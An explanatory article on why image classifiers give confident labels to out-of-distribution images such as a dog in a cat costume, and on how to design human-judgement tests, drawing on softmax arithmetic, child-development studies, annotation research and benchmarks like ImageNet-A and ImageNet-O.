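# Image classifiers on unusual images, and how to test whether their verdicts match human judgement

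## How a classifier comes to label an image unlike any it was trained on

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Developers make one by training a neural network on photographs that people have labelled. Classifiers are used to sort photo collections, screen medical scans and spot pedestrians for driving systems. A good classifier is usually right about new photographs that resemble its training photographs, but it also labels the photographs it receives that don't resemble them.

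In an invented example, a classifier with two labels, cat and dog, has been trained only on photographs of animals without clothes. Someone then gives it a photograph of a dog in a cat costume, with pointed felt ears, painted whiskers and a striped tail. Most people would presumably call the animal a dog, but the classifier may well return "cat" with a confidence of 98%. Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to the label it chose. Researchers call such a photograph an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is an image of a kind that the model's training images did not cover. The classifier computes the 98% by simple arithmetic, with no step that checks whether the image resembles the training photographs.

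### Scores, softmax and the 98%

A neural network takes in the pixel values of an image and puts out one number for each label. These numbers are the scores (logits, in the technical literature). A score can be positive or negative and of any size, and a higher score favours its label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

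P(cat) = e^(cat score) / (e^(cat score) + e^(dog score))

Two invented pairs of scores show what this does.

| Cat score | Dog score | e^(cat score) | e^(dog score) | P(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 403.4 | 7.4 | 98.2% |
| −6 | −10 | 0.00248 | 0.000045 | 98.2% |

Each score in the lower pair is 12 less than the corresponding score in the upper pair. Subtracting 12 multiplies both exponentials by e^(−12), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) sets out the same cancellation for any number of labels. With two labels the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the scores, so a gap of 4 always gives 98.2%. Softmax therefore discards any sign in the scores −6 and −10 that the image resembles neither animal.

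For each labelled photograph, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gave to the correct label. If the network's scores are 6 for cat and 2 for dog, the penalty is 0.018 when the photograph shows a cat and 4.018 when it shows a dog. The program then adjusts the network's internal settings slightly to reduce the penalty. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that this adjustment pushes the correct label's score up in proportion to 1 minus that label's probability, and pushes every other label's score down in proportion to its own probability. Both pushes have a strength of 0.982 for the misjudged dog and 0.018 for the cat. After many thousands of these adjustments, all made using photographs of ordinary cats and dogs, the network's scores separate the two.

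Real networks produce pairs much like the invented ones. Liu and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and compared its confidence on one CIFAR-10 picture, 1.0, with its confidence on a photograph of a house number, 0.99. They also summarised the raw scores by taking the logarithm of the softmax denominator (the negative of this is called the energy), and got 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 picture and 7.11 for the house number. For the two invented pairs it would be about 6.02 and −5.98. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pair from a network with a hundred labels, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998 and summaries of 32.49 and 14.08. The network ranked the correct label for the second picture 27th. Both pairs were chosen as illustrations, so they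 show that nearly identical confidences can come from very different raw scores, but not how often this happens.

Whether the overall level of the scores means anything is less settled than these pairs suggest. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), on methods that correct a network's probabilities after training, treats the level as arbitrary and requires a correction to give the same result when any constant is added to all the scores. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to raise the level for familiar images. Both positions can be right. Adding a constant to every score does not change the training penalty, so the penalty does not itself fix the level. Any link between level and familiarity is a by-product that a tester has to check on the model being tested.

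### Why the list forces an answer

Softmax divides 100% among the classifier's labels, with no share for "none of these", and the classifier returns the label with the largest share. If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", the largest share cannot fall below 50%, and a photograph of an airplane is labeled as one or the other. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), traces the difficulty to a "closed-world assumption" that images in use will come from the same source as the training images. It gives the example of a food classifier that labels its users' selfies as dishes.

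An even split of probability between the labels would hint that something was wrong. But an even split requires nearly equal scores, and nothing in ordinary training produces those for strange images. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) notes that even splits are uncommon on out-of-distribution inputs, because softmax tends to give most of the probability to the highest-scoring label.

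Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, attribute confident labels on unfamiliar images to what training rewards. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns features that differ between the two. If an airplane happens to have some of those features, the network can label it a cat or a dog with high confidence, however little it looks like either. The researchers also trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it images of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A standard method for detecting unfamiliar images from such features scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

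One way to handle unfamiliar images is to add a label for "anything else" and train it on assorted other pictures, but the developer then has to guess in advance what kinds of unusual image will arrive. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known categories and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The alternative is to let the classifier abstain, or decline to give a label, but this requires a rule for when to abstain.

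Even an ordinary photograph may fit none of the labels available to a classifier. ImageNet is a standard collection of more than a million photographs under 1,000 labels. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators re-examined 31,250 of its test photographs, covering 625 of the labels, and marked every label that applied. For 1,345 of them, or 4.3%, no label on the list was correct. The paper's scoring counts any answer to these photographs as right, since no better rule is available, so a classifier can score well even when the labels don't fit the pictures.

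### Two kinds of OOD input

The airplane and the costumed dog are unfamiliar in different ways. A dog in a costume, a cartoon cat and a cat in a badly blurred photograph are all known categories in an unfamiliar form. The right label is on the classifier's list, and a better classifier would return it. An airplane's category is missing from the list, so every available label is wrong and the only good response is to abstain.

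*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) formally defines two ways in which new images can differ from the training images. In a covariate shift, known categories appear in unfamiliar forms. The mix of images changes, but the probability of each label given the image, P(label | image), stays the same. In a semantic shift, the new images have labels that never occurred in training.

By that definition the costumed dog is a covariate shift, provided that the right answer is "dog". Saying that P(label | image) has stayed the same assumes a rule from images to labels that already covers costumes, and the training photographs do not supply one. In those photographs the cats, and only the cats, look like cats, so "name the species" and "name what the picture looks like" fit the training labels equally well. The two rules give different labels only when a dog is dressed as a cat. An animal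 shelter would want the species, while a shop sorting pictures of its costumes might reasonably want "cat".

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe the same problem with a classifier whose two labels are dog and vehicle, which could just as well be separating animals from vehicles. A cat belongs to a missing category if the label means "dog", but is an unfamiliar form of a known category if the label means "animal". When they built a set of test images, they left out categories that were ambiguous in this way. Anyone who wants to test costumes cannot do that, and has to decide first what the labels are supposed to mean.

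### The kinds of model

Four designs recur in the research on how classifiers compare with people.

Convolutional networks pass small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Because the same filter covers the whole image, a cat shifted to the left produces the same response further to the left, without the network having to learn this in training.

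*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and processes them as a sequence, as a language model processes words. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 patches. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on, and the network has to learn almost everything about how patches relate in space, which takes a lot of data. When trained on ImageNet alone, without strong measures against overfitting, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on about 300 million images, the largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same images. When used as classifiers, both designs compute one score per label and then apply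 a softmax, so the arithmetic behind the 98% applies to either.

Vision-language models learn from images and text together. One family matches images to descriptions, as CLIP does. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers of the same length and measures how closely the lists align. To use it as a classifier, the user writes a sentence for each label, such as "A photo of a dog." Each label's score is the image's alignment with that sentence, multiplied by a constant. The user can change the sentences at any time without retraining, and could add "a photo of a dog in a cat costume". CLIP must still choose among the sentences supplied, because the last step is again a softmax. The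 multiplier was capped at 100 during training. With a multiplier of 100, made-up alignments of 0.26 for cat and 0.22 for dog give scores of 26 and 22. The gap is again 4, so softmax gives cat 98.2%. Alignments of 0.10 and 0.06 would also give cat 98.2%, because the gap is the same.

Other vision-language models answer in words. Given the costumed dog, such a model might output "a dog dressed as a cat", which tells the user more than either label could. But to grade that answer against a list, a tester has to convert it into a label. Kisel and colleagues found that models sometimes gave categories outside the list even when the prompt contained all 1,000 labels and an instruction to choose one. When those answers were counted as errors, LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, had an accuracy of 52.75% on the re-annotated photographs. Converting each one to the nearest label on the list raised its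 accuracy to 62.82%. The same conversion raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only about one point.

### Acting on a wrong label

A wrong label matters most when another part of a system acts on it. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system reports with high confidence that nobody is in front of the car when somebody is. They propose a contest in which attackers submit images designed to make a classifier commit a "confident mistake", which means giving a wrong label, rather than abstaining, on an image whose label people agree on. The classifier can label each image a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. To stop it from abstaining on everything, they require it to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly.

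If the car's system had abstained, it could have braked or, as Yang and colleagues recommend in their survey, alerted the driver and handed over control, but a confident mistake triggers neither response. Low confidence is a somewhat useful trigger, since *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* found that confidence tends to be higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified or OOD ones. But when Li and colleagues set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images passed, more than 60% of OOD images also passed, on average across 14 networks and several score-based measures. With a cut-off like that, a car that hands over control only when its classifier is unsure would keep control for most unfamiliar images.

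## Deciding what the right answer is and asking people for it

A tester has to decide what the right answer is before calling a classifier's answer wrong. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, the right answer is obvious, because people would answer "dog" to any sensible question about what the animal is. If the dog is wearing a cat costume, the same people can give different answers depending on which question they are asked.

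### One photograph, three questions

Suppose that 100 people look at the photograph and answer three questions about it. The counts are invented.

| Question | "Dog" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|
| What animal is this? | 96 | 4 |
| What does this animal look like? | 18 | 82 |
| Which label fits the picture best, dog or cat? | 70 | 30 |

In the invented data, 80 of these people said that the animal was a dog and that it looked like a cat. They did not contradict themselves, because both statements are true. Another 16 answered "dog" to both questions, 2 answered "cat" to both, and 2 said it was a cat that looked like a dog.

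The classifier's label "cat" matches the answers of 4 of the 100 people when the question is what the animal is, 82 when it is what the animal looks like, and 30 when it is which label fits. A tester who reported only "agreement with people" could publish any of these figures for the same output.

Asking people which label fits best comes closest to the classifier's task, since the classifier also has to pick from a list. But each person has to decide whether "fits" means the species or the appearance, and the tester can't tell from the answer which they chose. If the tester knows what the classifier is for, a more specific question is safer, such as "What animal is this?" for a classifier that an animal shelter will use. The tester should also fix the wording before seeing the classifier's answers, to avoid the temptation to pick the question that gives the better result.

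### What children make of a disguise

Developmental psychologists have asked children about disguised animals and deceptive objects since at least the 1960s. Their studies are useful to someone testing a classifier mainly because psychologists still disagree about what the children's answers mean.

In *Constancy of generic identity in the years three to six*, DeVries (1969) put the mask of a fierce dog on a live cat in front of young children. The three- and four-year-olds were deeply confused about what the animal was, according to a summary in *Distinguishing between appearance and reality in a dressing-up game* (Hulsken et al., 2001). DeVries concluded that children of this age have not yet developed a concept of identity, and so believe the cat has turned into a dog.

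Hulsken and colleagues doubted that conclusion and tested children of three and four with a disguised experimenter. The children had to separate the person's pretend identity from the real one. They did so in only 44% of cases, but could tell who the person really was in 77%. If the task required knowing the real identity, then in about a third of cases the children knew who was under the disguise and still failed. The researchers think many of DeVries's children also knew that the cat was still a cat, but could not keep both its identity and its appearance in mind while answering questions.

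In studies published in 1989, Frank Keil told children stories about animals that doctors had altered. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a teaching page by Nicholaus Noles and Judith Danovitch, explains how to repeat the experiment with children aged five, seven and nine. In one story, doctors shave a raccoon, dye its fur black, bleach a white stripe down its back and implant a sack of something smelly. The child sees a picture of the result and says whether it is a skunk or a raccoon. Other stories turn one manufactured object into another, such as a coffeepot into a bird feeder. There are eight stories of each type, in random order. The experimenter asks for the child's reasons, and two people score each answer from 1 (the category has changed) to 3 (the category is the same).

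At all three ages, children typically accept that the manufactured object has become something else. With animals, five-year-olds are undecided or go by the new appearance, while older children increasingly insist that the raccoon is still a raccoon. A tester could find the same difference, with people naming an altered animal by its species and an altered object by what it has become. The stories are less informative about costumes, because surgery is permanent and a costume comes off. A five-year-old who accepts that surgery turned a raccoon into a skunk might still call a dressed-up dog a dog.

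Flavell, Flavell and Green (1983), in *Development of the appearance–reality distinction*, asked separately what an object looked like and what it was. Moll and Tomasello (2011) describe how preschool children saw an object that looked like a rock, then handled it and found that it was a sponge. The experimenters asked what it looked like and what it "really and truly" was. Most children between four and five answered both questions correctly.

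Younger children do much worse. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* reports results from a study with 16 children at each age. The children did four tasks on appearance and four on other people's false beliefs. In one appearance task, they watched white milk go into a glass wrapped in a red filter, then said what colour it looked and what colour it really was. Over all eight tasks, only one three-year-old scored significantly above chance, compared with seven four-year-olds and twelve five-year-olds. Because these results pool the two kinds of task, they don't show how the children did on appearance alone.

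Deák (2006), in *Do children really confuse appearance and reality?*, blames the format of the test for children's errors. The experimenter asks two questions in a row with the same two options, and some preschoolers repeat their first answer. Deák describes control tests with the same format but no deceptive objects. In one, children saw a square of fur with a bell attached and were asked what it was made of and then what it had, each time with the options "fur or a bell". Children who failed the appearance test also tended to give the same answer twice on the control tests. After allowing for age and verbal ability, scores on one kind of test accounted for up to 40% of the variance in scores on the other. In more natural conversation, three-year-olds readily accept that one object is both a dog and a puppet.

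Deák's explanation also fits the results from the disguised experimenter, since a child who gives the person's real identity twice gets one answer right and one wrong. It is probably incomplete, as 40% leaves most of the variation between children unexplained. Deák adds that the phrase "looks like" is ambiguous and seems to cause further errors. The ambiguity could affect adults too, since "It looks like a dog" can mean that something resembles a dog or that the speaker thinks it is one. For the costume, "Which animal does it resemble, whatever it really is?" would be clearer.

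Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, used clearer questions and got clearer answers. They showed three- and four-year-olds six sets of three pictures, such as a pig, a piggy bank and a cow, or a hound, a stuffed dog and a sheepdog. They asked, for example, which of the other two looked most like the pig, and which had the same kinds of insides. Four-year-olds chose the picture from the same category, such as the cow, for an average of 4.17 of the 6 sets when asked about insides, but for only 1.37 when asked about looks. Three-year-olds averaged 3.61 and 2.65. Half the children always heard the looks question first and half always heard the insides question first, so a habit of repeating the first answer could not favour either question.

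A tester can do the same with adults. If each person answers only one question about an image, no earlier answer can influence it. If each person has to answer both, half of them should get the questions in the opposite order.

### The rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues needed a way to decide the right answer for images they had never seen, because attackers in their contest could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. They planned to show each submission to at least three human judges. Each judge would first say whether the photograph contains a bird or a depiction of one, then whether it contains a bicycle or a depiction of one. Toys, paintings, stuffed animals and cartoons count as depictions.

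Each of these questions has four possible answers: definitely yes, probably yes, probably no and definitely no. To choose a definite answer, a judge must also be confident that no other judge will guess the opposite, so judges have to predict disagreement as well as report their own opinion.

If one of the two categories is definitely absent and the other may be present, the judge marks the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle, then says whether it is complete, whether anything is in front of it, and whether it is real. A photorealistic computer rendering is acceptable, but a drawing, sculpture or toy is not. An image is valid only if every judge is certain that one category is present and the other absent, and if the object is real, is fully visible and fills at least half of the image. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) say they would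 discard an image of a bird riding a bicycle. They would also discard an aerial view of a park, because what it shows is not obvious.

Brown and colleagues count a wrong label as a confident mistake only if the judges were unanimous about the image. The classifier's developers choose when it abstains, so no set percentage makes a mistake "confident". A classifier that calls a bird a bicycle with 51% confidence has made a confident mistake, unless its developers set it to abstain at 51%.

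With "dog" and "cat" in place of "bird" and "bicycle", the costumed dog would probably fail.

| Requirement | Dog in a cat costume |
|---|---|
| Every judge is certain that a dog is present | Probably met |
| Every judge is certain that no cat, or depiction of a cat, is present | Probably not met |
| Nothing covers any part of the dog | Not met, since the costume does |
| The dog is real | Met |
| The dog is complete and at least half of the image | Depends on the photograph |

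The rules count a stuffed animal as a depiction, so a judge could reasonably count a cat costume as one too. Even a judge who disagreed would have to be sure that no other judge would guess "yes", and one doubtful answer is enough to reject the image. Such a contest would therefore not count it as a confident mistake if a classifier labelled the costumed dog "cat" with 98% confidence, even if every judge knew that the animal was a dog.

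A tester who wants to include animals in costume has to drop the requirement that nothing covers the animal, and could ask judges the single question "What animal is this?" The contest needed few such exceptions because birds are rarely disguised as bicycles. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles partly because people can reliably tell them apart in any image.

### What unanimity gains and what it removes

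The contest had good reason to count only unmistakable birds and bicycles, because a wrong answer on such an image is hard to excuse. A single confident mistake was to disqualify a classifier, and prize money depended on it, so developers would have contested any doubtful label. They could appeal to a review board, which could bring in more judges or decide for itself.

Requiring unanimity becomes stricter as the number of judges grows. In this table, the judges answer independently and each has the same chance of answering "dog". In the middle row that chance is 0.9, so the chance that all of them answer "dog" is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for three judges and 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135 for nineteen.

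| Share of people who would answer "dog" | Chance that 3 judges all do | Chance that 19 judges all do |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94% | 68% |
| 90% | 73% | 14% |
| 70% | 34% | 0.1% |

Three judges can agree on an image even when many other people would not. An image that 30% of people would judge differently still has about a one in three chance of passing. The contest guards against this by requiring judges to be certain and to consider what others would answer. If nineteen judges had to agree, an image that 98% of people agree on would fail about a third of the time.

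Requiring unanimity also removes images that a test of unusual images ought to include. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) analysed 10,668 image-label pairs that participants in an online challenge had submitted because they expected a machine to get them wrong. Parrish and colleagues counted a pair as clear if at least 66% of annotators agreed that the label applied, or that it didn't. Even under this fairly lenient rule, 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous. For the label "bird", 1,433 of 2,781 pairs were ambiguous, just over half. Annotators would presumably disagree much less about ordinary photographs, but a tester looking for a classifier's weaknesses will also collect difficult images.

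The annotators disagreed or were unsure about whether "bird" applied to a painting of a bird, a whole roasted chicken and the bird mascot of a sports team. If the mascot was a person in a bird suit, it is much like the costumed dog. Because the contest requires unanimity, a classifier could handle all such images badly without affecting its result. That rule suits a test meant to prove that a classifier makes inexcusable mistakes, but not one meant to find out what it does with disguises.

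The main contest seems never to have taken place. When Brown and Olsson announced the challenge on 13 September 2018, they said the prize contest would open once someone had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks in a warm-up. The project's code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists an entry from December 2019 by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on all of those attacks while answering 80% of the images. The organisers wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest, but the page still describes the warm-up as under way and lists no later entries. The judges helped select the contest's ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles, but it is not known how often they would have agreed about images from determined attackers.

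### Asking people in a laboratory

Vision researchers usually want to know what people see at a glance, so they need a different procedure. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared people and classifiers on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. They recorded 85,120 answers from 90 people, about 950 each.

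The participants sat in a dark room, 107 centimetres from a calibrated screen. Each image appeared in the centre of the screen, roughly 5.6 centimetres wide, for 200 milliseconds. A mask of visual noise, with coarse variations stronger than fine ones, then replaced it. The participant then had to choose one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. Researchers call this a forced choice because participants can't abstain. Images from the different categories came up equally often and in random order.

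The experimenters show the image briefly and then cover it with a mask of noise to make the comparison with classifiers fairer. A typical classifier processes an image in one pass from input to output. In the brain, later stages of visual processing also send signals back to earlier ones. This feedback takes time, so the short display and the mask limit how much it can contribute.

To compare the classifiers with people, Geirhos and colleagues converted the classifiers' answers from ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the same 16 categories. They used WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, so a classifier that answered with a breed of dog got credit for "dog".

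#### Viewing time

Geirhos and colleagues point out that people might have been more accurate if they had seen each image for longer than 200 milliseconds, so a classifier that beats them here has only beaten people who had a brief look. Extra time could also change people's answer for the costumed dog. At a glance, a person may notice the pointed ears and striped tail and choose "cat", but a few seconds later they may notice the dog's muzzle or the strap that holds the ears on. This is a guess, as Geirhos and colleagues did not test costumes.

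How long people should see each image depends on the purpose of the comparison. A shelter worker can look at a photograph for as long as necessary, so the people whose answers are compared with a shelter classifier's should be able to as well. A brief display is better for testing whether a classifier resembles the early stages of human vision, and researchers have also used brief displays to study how people respond to adversarial examples.

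#### Answer options

A forced choice gets a label from every person for every image, which makes it easy to compare people with a classifier that cannot abstain. But it doesn't record how sure people are, so a participant who is certain that an image shows a dog and one who guessed "dog" produce the same record. A random guess is right 6.25% of the time with 16 categories and half the time with two, so accuracy figures from lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

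Parrish and colleagues let their annotators say that a label applied, that it didn't, or that they were unsure. "Unsure" was the most common answer for 2,039 pairs, or about a fifth. A forced choice would have turned all of those doubtful answers into definite ones. For the picture of a dog dressed as a cat, a tester could offer "dog", "cat", "both or neither" and "can't tell". Someone who recognises the costume is not confused about the picture, so they should not have to choose "can't tell".

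The instructions matter as much as the options. Participants in the laboratory had to pick the "correct" category. This works well for a blurred photo of a dog, because the animal usually still looks like a dog. It works less well for a cue-conflict image, in which two features, usually shape and texture, point to different labels. The costumed dog has the same problem, since "correct" could mean the animal or the costume.

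#### Number of observers

Geirhos and colleagues tested relatively few people on many images each. They checked everyone's eyesight, kept the viewing distance constant and timed the display to the millisecond. An online survey can reach many more people, but they will use different screens and may not pay attention. The laboratory design is good for finding out exactly how particular people respond and whether they make the same mistakes on the same images. It is not designed to estimate what share of the public would call the costumed dog a dog.

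With few observers, the majority verdict can easily be wrong. Suppose 60% of the public would answer "dog" and the rest "cat". A majority of a random panel of three would answer "cat" about 35% of the time. With nineteen people the figure falls to about 19%, so a close question needs a large panel. When nearly everyone agrees, three people are usually enough.

### Changing the question changes the label

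Parrish and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a question affects people's answers. They asked about 8,326 of their image-label pairs in two ways. Nineteen annotators saw an image and said whether the label applied to it. Fourteen others saw a machine's verdict on whether the label applied, and said whether that verdict was correct. The researchers then converted the second group's answers into the same form as the first group's. For example, if the machine's verdict was that an image contained no lipstick and an annotator called it wrong, they counted this as a vote that the image did contain lipstick.

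For 35.8% of the pairs, the two versions led to different verdicts under the 66% rule. Nearly all of these changes were between a clear verdict and an ambiguous one. Only 15 pairs went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. In one of them, 73.7% of annotators said an image did not show a canoe. In the version where a machine had concluded that it did, 71.4% of the other group said it showed a canoe.

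The canoe example suggests that people may defer to a machine's answer, although the paper also gives an example in which the verdict moved away from the machine's answer. Other differences could have contributed. The annotators who checked the machine came from the United States and India, while the first group also included Canadians, and judging whether a machine was right to answer "no" is harder than judging whether a label applies. Annotators also agreed with each other less when asked about the machine. They scored 0.20, compared with 0.47 when asked directly, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pairs were also difficult, since each had caused disagreement among the annotators or between them and a machine.

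In a statistical model of the answers, the form of the task explained more of the variation than the choice of label did, and about eight times as much as the annotator's country did. For the costume, it is safest to ask people about the photograph without showing them the classifier's answer. If they are asked whether "cat" is correct, some may go along with the classifier, and others may decide that "cat" fairly describes the costume.

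### Keeping disagreement as a soft label

Sometimes people still disagree about an image however carefully the tester asks. The tester can take a majority vote, discard the image or keep the disagreement as a soft label, which records the share of people who gave each answer. If 70 of 100 people choose "dog" and 30 choose "cat", the soft label is 0.70 for dog and 0.30 for cat. A majority vote would label the image "dog", just as if all 100 people had chosen it.

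Collecting soft labels mostly means keeping answers that a majority vote would discard. Everyone gets the same question and options, answers without seeing other people's answers, and may say they are unsure. The tester stores each answer separately, along with any relevant information about the person. Parrish and colleagues collected 19 answers for each pair in their direct task, from seven people in the United States, seven in India and five in Canada. They note that this is enough to use soft labels, although their own analysis sorts the pairs into clear and ambiguous ones, as standard image collections do.

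A soft label from a few people is very imprecise. With three people, the share for "dog" can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the true share is 70%, the typical sampling error is about 26 percentage points with three people, 11 with nineteen and 5 with a hundred. Nineteen answers are therefore enough to show that an image divides people, but not to reliably distinguish a 60% share from a 70% one.

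Disagreement isn't worth keeping when it comes from people reading the question differently. In the invented data, 96% of people answered "dog" when asked what the animal was, and 18% did when asked what it looked like. Suppose two-thirds of people take "Which label fits best?" as a question about the species and the rest take it as a question about appearance. About 64 people in every 100 will then answer "dog" because of the species and 6 because of the appearance, giving a soft label of 0.70. Hardly anyone is uncertain about the animal, although the label makes it look that way. The tester has averaged the answers to two questions, and should separate the questions before collecting more answers.

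Asking some participants for their reasons, as Keil did with children, is an easy way to catch this. If they explain "cat" by saying that the picture shows a cat costume, the question needs rewording. If they say they saw a cat, the disagreement is about the image, and a soft label is a reasonable way to record it. Disagreement that comes from careless clicking or a badly displayed image should not go into a soft label.

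Differences between groups of people need to be handled separately. For one artistic depiction of a bird, 67% of the American annotators said that the label "bird" applied, 60% of the Canadians said that it did not, and all of the Indian annotators were unsure. Combining their answers into a single soft label would hide these differences, and the label would change if the tester recruited more people from one country. Parrish and colleagues recommend choosing annotators from the communities that the model will affect. If the model will serve several communities, the tester can keep a soft label for each.

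Soft labels also change what counts as a mistake. When only 30% of people answer "cat" for the costumed dog and there is no agreed label, the tester can't record a confident mistake, but can compare the classifier's probabilities with people's answers. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 is far from the soft label of 0.30. Developers can also train classifiers on soft labels instead of a single correct answer for each image.

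## Choosing the test images

A tester who has settled on a question, such as "What animal is this?", needs more than one picture to ask it about. If a classifier calls a costumed dog a cat, the cause could have been the costume, a dark room or an odd camera angle, and the tester can't tell which from a single picture. Researchers have taken most of their unusual images from four sources.

| Source | Example | Right answer | Good for | Poor for |
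|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard natural photographs | ImageNet-A, ObjectNet | On the label list | Finding mistakes that could happen in use | Finding the cause, because many things differ at once |
| Objects outside the label list | ImageNet-O | Abstain | Testing whether confidence drops for unfamiliar objects | Comparing the classifier's labels with people's |
| Drawings and other renditions | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | On the label list | Testing recognition without photographic detail | Predicting mistakes on photographs |
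| Controlled distortions | ImageNet-C | On the label list | Measuring how accuracy falls as one change grows | Predicting mistakes on undamaged photographs |

The costumed dog belongs with the hard natural photographs. But a tester can still change the image gradually, which is the main advantage of a distortion, by dressing the dog in more and more of the costume.

### What each source offers

Unedited photographs are the closest to the images a classifier will process in use. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes ObjectNet as about 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual poses, taken from varied angles against diverse backgrounds. Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories are also in ImageNet, so anyone testing an ImageNet classifier has to leave out photographs from the other 200.

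A web search is a cheaper source of photographs, but the labels may be wrong. For *Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild*, Lymperaiou, Thomas and Stamou (2023) searched for types of cat, took about 50 results for each and treated the search term as the correct label. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 90% on Siamese cats and 12% on leopard cats. If a classifier keeps confusing two types, it may be biased, or the search engine may have returned the wrong cats. The researchers acknowledge that someone would have to check the pictures to find out.

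Drawings lack much of the texture and colour of photographs. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white drawings covering all 1,000 ImageNet labels. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, embroideries, toys and other renditions covering 200 of them. A toy in ImageNet-R is labelled as the thing it represents, but people may not agree with that label, so look-alikes need a separate test.

To create a controlled distortion, a program makes one measured change to an ordinary photograph, such as adding blur. The right answer is already known, and the original photograph serves as a comparison. However, few real photographs are flawed in only one way.

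### ImageNet-A: photographs that a classifier got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A by searching for photographs that people find clear but a classifier gets wrong. They selected the photographs without altering them to fool a model, despite the word "adversarial" in the paper's title.

They began with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, chosen so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. Taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier would not count as serious. They then downloaded photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, the photo site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label a confidence above 15%.

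Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common among the remaining photographs, so the researchers kept at most 15 examples of each. Graduate students who had memorised the categories then picked out clear photographs that showed only one category. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the selection by hand. The full collection has 7,500 photographs.

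A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A images correctly. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories, classifiers of the time usually scored 90% or more. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students could label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Training a ResNet-50 first on a collection about ten times the size of ImageNet raised its score to 11.41%. DeiT-base, the best vision transformer they tested, reached 28.2%.

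The filter had already deleted about 89% of the dragonfly photographs because a ResNet-50 did too well on them, so the 2.17% does not measure ResNet-50's accuracy on difficult photographs in general, let alone on all photographs. The poor results of networks with other designs are more informative, because those networks had played no part in the filtering. The comparison between designs is still not quite fair, since the filter picked out ResNet-50's weaknesses, and similar networks probably share more of those weaknesses than other networks do.

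The researchers looked at tens of thousands of candidate images and described some recurring mistakes. Classifiers tended to label images containing snow as shovels, wood as nails, and hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds. One classifier labelled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These observations suggest that the background often determines the label, but the photographs differ in too many ways to prove it.

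### ImageNet-O: objects with no correct label

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from pictures on which a classifier should have low confidence. They started with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet, and removed everything in the usual 1,000 categories. They kept the remaining pictures that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those categories with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. For instance, ImageNet-O includes pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which has no ImageNet label, although triceratops does.

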